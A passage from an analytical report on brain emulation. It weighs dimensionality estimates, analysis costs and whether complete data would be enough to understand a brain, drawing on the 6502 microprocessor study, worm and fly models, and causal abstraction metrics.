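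Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers count components. The participation ratio gives most weight to the largest ones. Manley and colleagues instead looked for patterns shared by two separate groups of neurons, a method that can count even a faint pattern if it is reliable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PCA-based estimates often level off when this method's estimates do not. If 10,000 components follow the 1/n rule exactly, the participation ratio is only 58. With 86 billion components, billions of them faint, it would still be only about 400 (own arithmetic). So a low participation ratio doesn't show that researchers can ignore the rest of the activity.

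Even a correct count of dimensions from PCA may not show how simple the neural activity is, because methods that can follow curves might describe it with far fewer numbers. The Transmitter compares the activity to an article printed on a sheet of paper that someone has folded into a crane. PCA would find the crane's three dimensions, but you have to unfold the paper to read the article, and the flat sheet has only two.

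### How few neurons a simple task needs

Gao and Ganguli's theory explains why neural activity in controlled experiments has so few dimensions. They define neuronal task complexity (NTC), which is roughly the number of different activity patterns that could occur during a task if neural activity changes smoothly. Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction for 600 milliseconds, and its neural activity stays similar across 90 degrees of direction and 100 milliseconds of time. About 4 × 6 = 24 different patterns could occur (own arithmetic, ignoring constant factors). The activity can't have more dimensions than that, even if researchers record every neuron in the brain. Gao and Ganguli confirmed that this limit explained the low dimensionality in recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions.

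They also calculate how many neurons are needed to recover the shape of the activity:

M ≥ (K / ε) × log(NTC)

K is the number of task parameters (two in the reaching example, direction and time), and ε is the acceptable error as a fraction. For the reaching task with a 10 per cent error, M is about 60 neurons. A task with ten parameters, each with ten distinguishable values, has 10 billion possible patterns but needs only about 2,300 neurons (own arithmetic, with natural logarithms). *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* supports the general idea, finding that recordings of tens of neurons in monkey visual cortex were enough to identify the strongest shared patterns.

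The formula applies to activity averaged over repetitions. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli consider neurons that respond to P stimuli with patterns in K dimensions. The number of recorded neurons, M, must exceed K, and so must P and the signal-to-noise ratio times √(MP). Recording 10,000 neurons over 10,000 stimuli would be about enough for 1,000 dimensions at a ratio of 0.1, as would 50,000 neurons over 2,000 stimuli (own arithmetic).

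This trade-off suits an emulation because reading more neurons costs almost nothing, while every extra trial requires running the whole brain again. At five seconds each, 10,000 trials would cost about 83,000 dollars and 2,000 trials about 17,000. Researchers could also average over a moment that would happen only once in a living brain. They could restore the snapshot from just before it and run the next second a hundred times with different random numbers, for about 170 dollars.

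Both results assume that the activity pattern is spread over the neurons roughly at random, so almost any sample contains part of it. They are also much less useful for studying everyday life than a simple task, because a person's possible experiences have so many parameters that the NTC sets no practical limit on the number of dimensions.

### Sampling, projecting and averaging

The easiest way to save money is to analyse only some of the neurons. An autoencoder for 100,000 neurons from across the brain would cost between 6,400 and 26,000 dollars to train, depending on the number of samples. At one byte per spike count, the training data would take up 0.4 to 1.6 petabytes, less than a tenth of what Gemma Scope used. But the emulation has to simulate all 86 billion neurons, because the chosen ones depend on the rest. Analysing fewer neurons therefore removes almost all the cost of the analysis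 but none of the 0.7 to 2.7 billion dollars for running the brain. Researchers can reduce the running cost only by asking questions that need fewer samples.

The choice of neurons also affects how many dimensions the sampled activity has. Wang and colleagues compared random samples from the whole zebrafish brain with samples from one region and with groups of neurons that had similar activity. For the same number of neurons, the random samples had the most dimensions and the similar neurons the fewest. An emulation's operators could easily sample neurons from the whole brain, which is very difficult with electrodes. But a purely random sample of a human brain would consist mostly of granule cells in the cerebellum, so taking a fixed number of neurons from each region and cell type would make sense.

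Random projection uses every neuron but keeps fewer numbers. The software gives each neuron a random weight, adds up the weighted spike counts, and repeats this with new weights for each sum. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that about 20,000 sums are enough to preserve the distances between 16 billion samples to within 10 per cent, however many neurons there are. The sums would fill 640 terabytes at two bytes each. Calculating them would add about 0.3 per cent to the emulation's computation, because only neurons that have just fired contribute, and they are about a tenth of the total. A projection can show that two moments were similar, but researchers would have to examine individual neurons to find out which ones made them similar.

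Averages over regions or cell types are easier to interpret. With 100,000 regions and ten cell types in each, there would be a million averages, and training an autoencoder on them would cost between $0.6 million and $2.6 million. But averaging removes the kind of fine-grained pattern that Manley and colleagues found.

When researchers already know what they are looking for, a probe avoids most of these costs. Running the emulation for 10,000 five-second examples still costs 83,000 dollars, the same as for 10,000 trials, but applying the finished probe to all 86 billion neurons takes only 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP per reading. The probe should be trained on a sample of neurons, a projection or the largest components, because a formula with 86 billion weights can fit 10,000 examples perfectly by chance. Pospisil and Pillow found that the main components in the mouse's visual cortex represented visual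 features far more reliably than single neurons did, and that models predicted the components' responses over 25 per cent better.

### Rare and faint signals

A sample of 100,000 neurons includes one neuron in 860,000. If only 1,000 neurons carry a signal, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 0.1 per cent. If a million carry it, the chance rises to 69 per cent, but a single neuron would rarely be enough to recognise the signal. Sampling by region and cell type helps only if the important neurons belong to a group that someone has already identified.

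Random projection has a similar weakness, because it can miss a change in a small number of neurons. Between two unrelated moments, about 15 billion neurons differ in whether they have just fired. Changing 1,000 neurons alters the squared distance between those moments by less than a ten-millionth of its value, while the projection can distort that distance by up to 10 per cent. A probe could easily detect the change if researchers knew which 1,000 neurons to read.

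A full recording may reveal signals that are too faint to use in any small sample of neurons. Suppose a signal changes each neuron's activity by a thousandth of its normal random variation. If the activity of 100,000 neurons were combined in the best way, the signal would be about a third as large as the noise. With 86 billion neurons, it would be nearly 300 times as large as the noise. This assumes that the noise in each neuron is independent, and the correlations that Dahmen and colleagues measured could greatly reduce the advantage of recording more neurons.

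Rare events are a problem even with every neuron included. A pattern that occurs once every three years would appear only 4 to 17 times in 13 to 51 years of experience. Using a feature for it would improve an autoencoder's results very little, so training would probably leave it out. Language models provide some evidence that such omissions matter. McDougall and colleagues note that smaller sparse autoencoders completely miss some features that larger ones find, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem. They also found that less frequently active features tend to be easier to interpret, so the missing ones may include some of the most informative.

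Nobody knows whether the many faint dimensions in the mouse cortex are important. Manley and colleagues suggest that they may reflect internal and possibly cognitive processes, but a lack of connection to behaviour could also mean that they do very little. Researchers could test this directly on an emulation by disturbing activity in all but the largest few thousand components and checking whether the emulated person still spoke, remembered and made decisions normally. One simulated hour of this test would cost about $6,000 at the spiking level and $60 million at the electrophysiological level.

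## Whether data volume is what limits understanding: evidence from small systems

An emulated brain would take so much storage and computing to analyse that its size looks like the main obstacle to understanding it. Researchers can test this on systems small enough to record completely and rerun at will. If they readily understand those systems, size is probably the problem, but if they don't, more storage and faster chips won't be enough.

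### A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a computer chip as if it were an animal's brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every connection, much as researchers map a brain's wiring. That map made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

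Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they only started up. It produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second, close to the 1.3 gigabytes of activations from one conversation with Kimi K3. All three recordings come to about 45 gigabytes (own arithmetic), which fits on a cheap memory stick.

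The chip is a good test because engineers already know how it works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, an adder may sum the numbers in two registers (stores that hold one byte each) and write the result back. The adder consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to a description like this, and found that none of them did.

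| Analysis | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several types, such as transistors that store a value and transistors that invert a signal | The groups are real, but they don't reveal how the chip computes |
| Disabling each transistor in turn | 186 transistors that stopped only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few strong relationships | None of the five published examples directly controls brightness |
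| Looking for joint patterns among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group | Very simple interactions produce these brain-like statistics |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves and differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | Several links between regions | Some links are real, but in *Pitfall* the analysis missed one from the accumulator, which holds results, to the other registers |
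| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals matter, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

The experiment in the second row corresponds to ablation in a language model. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Forcing on any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 1,565 had no effect (the published counts add up to one more than the total). Jonas and Kording warn that a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors". They call that conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple operations that many programs use.

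The interpretation in the last row relied heavily on prior knowledge. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared each one with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list, they would have had no obvious way to tell which component was the clock.

Sorting transistors by their wiring partly worked. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording applied an algorithm to the part of the chip that contains three registers. The algorithm found groups that a chip designer would recognise, including transistors that connect the registers to a shared data line. All the transistors are physically of one type, so the algorithm must have grouped them by their places in the circuit. An algorithm like this could help find repeated parts in a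 brain's wiring, but a person would still have to work out what the parts do.

### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, objects that chips are unusually resistant to these methods. Engineers design a computer in separate layers, so the people who make the transistors need to know nothing about games. As a result, a single transistor's activity has very little to do with what is on the screen. Brains develop and learn by small adjustments that affect the whole system, and the post argues that this ties their internal activity more closely to the outside world. It cites neurons that respond to one celebrity, and experiments in which researchers erase particular memories in animals. Training also adjusts a language model gradually, and researchers have found many recognisable features in such models.

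This is a good reason not to treat the chip as conclusive evidence about neuroscience. But it doesn't show that complete data are enough for understanding, because researchers also have complete data on language models and still can't explain most of their answers. Even according to the post, nobody can give a thorough mechanical account of either a brain or a language model.

Jonas and Kording agree that brains and chips differ greatly, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one kind of transistor, far fewer modules than a brain, and no randomness. Scientists can also control it completely.

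In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing the methods on trained networks instead. These resemble brains more than chips do and are just as easy to observe and alter.

### Testing many parts at once

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did this with a very small network that played *Space Invaders*. They developed it with an evolutionary algorithm that changed the connections as well as their strengths. The network received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose among six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

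When researchers removed one neuron at a time, losing the neuron numbered 0 did almost no harm. But when they removed one connection at a time, the most damaging loss was neuron 0's connection to itself, even though removing the whole neuron also removes that connection. A likely explanation is that the connection keeps neuron 0 under control, so cutting it alone leaves the neuron active and disruptive. Testing one part at a time can't resolve such cases, even if researchers test every part.

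Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

value of part i = average of [score(S + i) − score(S)]

The Shapley value of part i is the average change in score when i is added to the network, taken over many random orders of adding the parts to an empty network. S is the set of parts already present when i is added. If either of two parts is enough to score one point, removing just one changes nothing, so a test of single parts gives both a value of zero. The Shapley calculation gives each a value of one half, because whichever is added first adds the point. By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

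The method needs far more runs. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders, and doing the same for the 6502 would take about 3.5 million simulated starts of each game instead of 3,510 (own arithmetic). Silencing every neuron in an emulated brain already takes more computation than is feasible, and this method would multiply that by a thousand. It also produces only a ranking. It can show that neuron 0 matters, but Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's mechanisms separately to find out why.

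### Checking an explanation is easier than finding one

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 ways of scoring an explanation on ten systems that people already understand. These include the 6502, a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a small language-model-like network built to sort numbers. For each system, they first wrote a correct simple explanation and several wrong ones. For the 6502, the correct explanations describe the transistors' behaviour in terms of logic gates or program instructions.

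Scores based on passive observation often failed, because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in ordinary use. The reliable scores came from changing the system and checking whether the explanation predicted the result. Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the causal abstraction error, is essentially:

error = average of D(E after change ν, τ(M after change μ))

M is the detailed system, E is the proposed explanation, and τ translates the detailed state into the explanation's terms. D measures how far the translated result from M is from the result of E. For example, a proposed explanation might be that an instruction adds the numbers in two registers. A researcher sets one register to 5 in the explanation (ν) and sets the corresponding parts of the simulated chip to the binary code for 5 (μ). After running both, the researcher translates the chip's state back into a number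 and compares the answers. The researcher also disturbs parts of the chip that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, to check that they are.

Testing about 30 changes was enough to expose a wrong explanation in most of the systems. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rarely the explanation fails, not on the size of the system. Exposing an explanation that fails in one situation in a thousand takes a few thousand tests. The result for most systems is encouraging for brain emulation, because 30 one-second tests on a spiking model would cost about 50 dollars at the rental price assumed earlier (own arithmetic).

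But someone must first supply E and τ, and Méloux and colleagues wrote both by hand for every system. They warn that a sufficiently contrived translation could make a bad explanation pass. They suggest that a computer could search for explanations by trying to reduce the error, but leave this for future work.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is the usual example of a small brain that a wiring diagram was not enough to explain. It has 302 neurons by the standard count. The wiring diagram that researchers published in 1986 has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. At the 12.4 bytes per synapse used earlier for a human snapshot, the whole diagram would take less than 100 kilobytes (own arithmetic).

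Yet no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning all remain goals. A newer model, BAAIWorm, combines simple sensory input with realistic zigzag movement.

Much of this failure is due to missing measurements. The wiring diagram shows where synapses are but not how strongly they act. A 2019 revision estimated their strength indirectly, from the number of microscope slices each one spanned. Researchers have electrical recordings for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's builders had to infer many values from other species.

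The worm's chemistry is a larger gap. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel outside synapses, and researchers have identified 461 pairings of these with receptors. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because some travelled outside synapses.

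Recordings of the worm's activity are incomplete too. Schons reports that the best ones cover about half of its neurons, and less than a third when the worm can move freely, because its head swings so fast that software loses track of the cells. He raises this in reply to critics who treat the lack of a worm emulation as evidence against brain emulation in general.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the failure comes from missing data and how much from a lack of ideas. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute OpenWorm's limits partly to computing problems and partly to poor understanding of how the worm turns sensory information into behaviour. But better measurements might improve that understanding. The worm is therefore weak evidence that complete data would not be enough, because researchers have never had complete data on it.

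### Predicting flies and fish

The fruit fly is a stronger case for collecting more data. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues released a model of the fly's whole brain, based on the wiring of about 140,000 neurons. Each model neuron responds according to the strength of its inputs and whether they excite or inhibit it. The model leaves out most of the other details that worm researchers are still trying to measure.

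Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and tracked how activity spread. They also activated or silenced other neurons in the model to predict which ones contribute to feeding, then tested predictions in live flies. Schons writes that the firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies to a reasonable degree. Zanichelli and colleagues call the predictions for feeding and grooming successful, though Shiu co-wrote that assessment.

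Researchers can therefore answer some useful questions with a simple model that has accurate wiring. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to sensation, which probably makes them easier to predict from wiring than most behaviour. Most of the simulated brain stayed silent, and the model can't reproduce flight, courtship or learning. Shiu and colleagues also began with neurons whose role they knew, such as the ones that detect sugar, so their success depended on earlier research as well as on the wiring.

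Other researchers try to forecast activity without modelling the biology. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, measures how well programs predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish. In similar work on the worm, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds, but longer forecasts were much less successful.

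Forecasts can test whether a model is accurate, but they don't measure understanding. An emulation that replays exactly can forecast its own activity perfectly by running again. Its operators could get a perfect score on a test like ZAPBench and still not know why the emulated person said yes instead of no.

### Data or concepts

Jonas and Kording describe a popular belief among neuroscientists that they mainly lack data, and that large datasets and good algorithms will lead to fundamental insights. Schons similarly argues that the central difficulty in emulating a brain is getting enough data to set the model's parameters, and he expects that building brains on computers will lead people to understand them. An emulation would also make experiments easy, since researchers could repeat any moment with any neuron switched off. On this view, once researchers have the data, the remaining work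 is mostly computing.

Others think a lack of concepts limits understanding. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) imagines neuroscientists studying ordinary computers. One of them collects a hundred machines damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the video card is necessary for video, which is true but doesn't explain how a computer works. Brown concludes that neuroscience keeps discovering effects without a strong theory of the mechanisms behind them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs.

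In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording question what kind of explanation to look for. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may likewise be much simpler than the finished brain. If so, there may be a short explanation of how a brain came about, even if there is no short explanation of its activity. Such an explanation would be more useful for finding general principles than for working out why a particular emulated person made a particular decision.

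Research on the worm and the fly supports the view that data limits our understanding of living brains, since missing measurements clearly hold researchers back. A running emulation would not have that limit, because its operators could read and alter every variable. If the builders had guessed some of the values, the emulation would differ from the original brain, but the operators could still study it completely. The chip, the game-playing network and language models are better guides to a running emulation, because researchers had complete data on all three and still needed ideas about what to look for.

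The chip study does not, however, rule out the more ambitious version of the data view. Jonas and Kording used three complicated programs and a fixed set of common analyses. They write that the results would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known to search for an adder. An emulation's operators could control its inputs in this way. A program could also propose thousands of explanations and test each one with Méloux and colleagues' method. The 6502 would be an easy place to try this, because engineers could immediately tell whether the program had found the registers and the adder without being told they exist.
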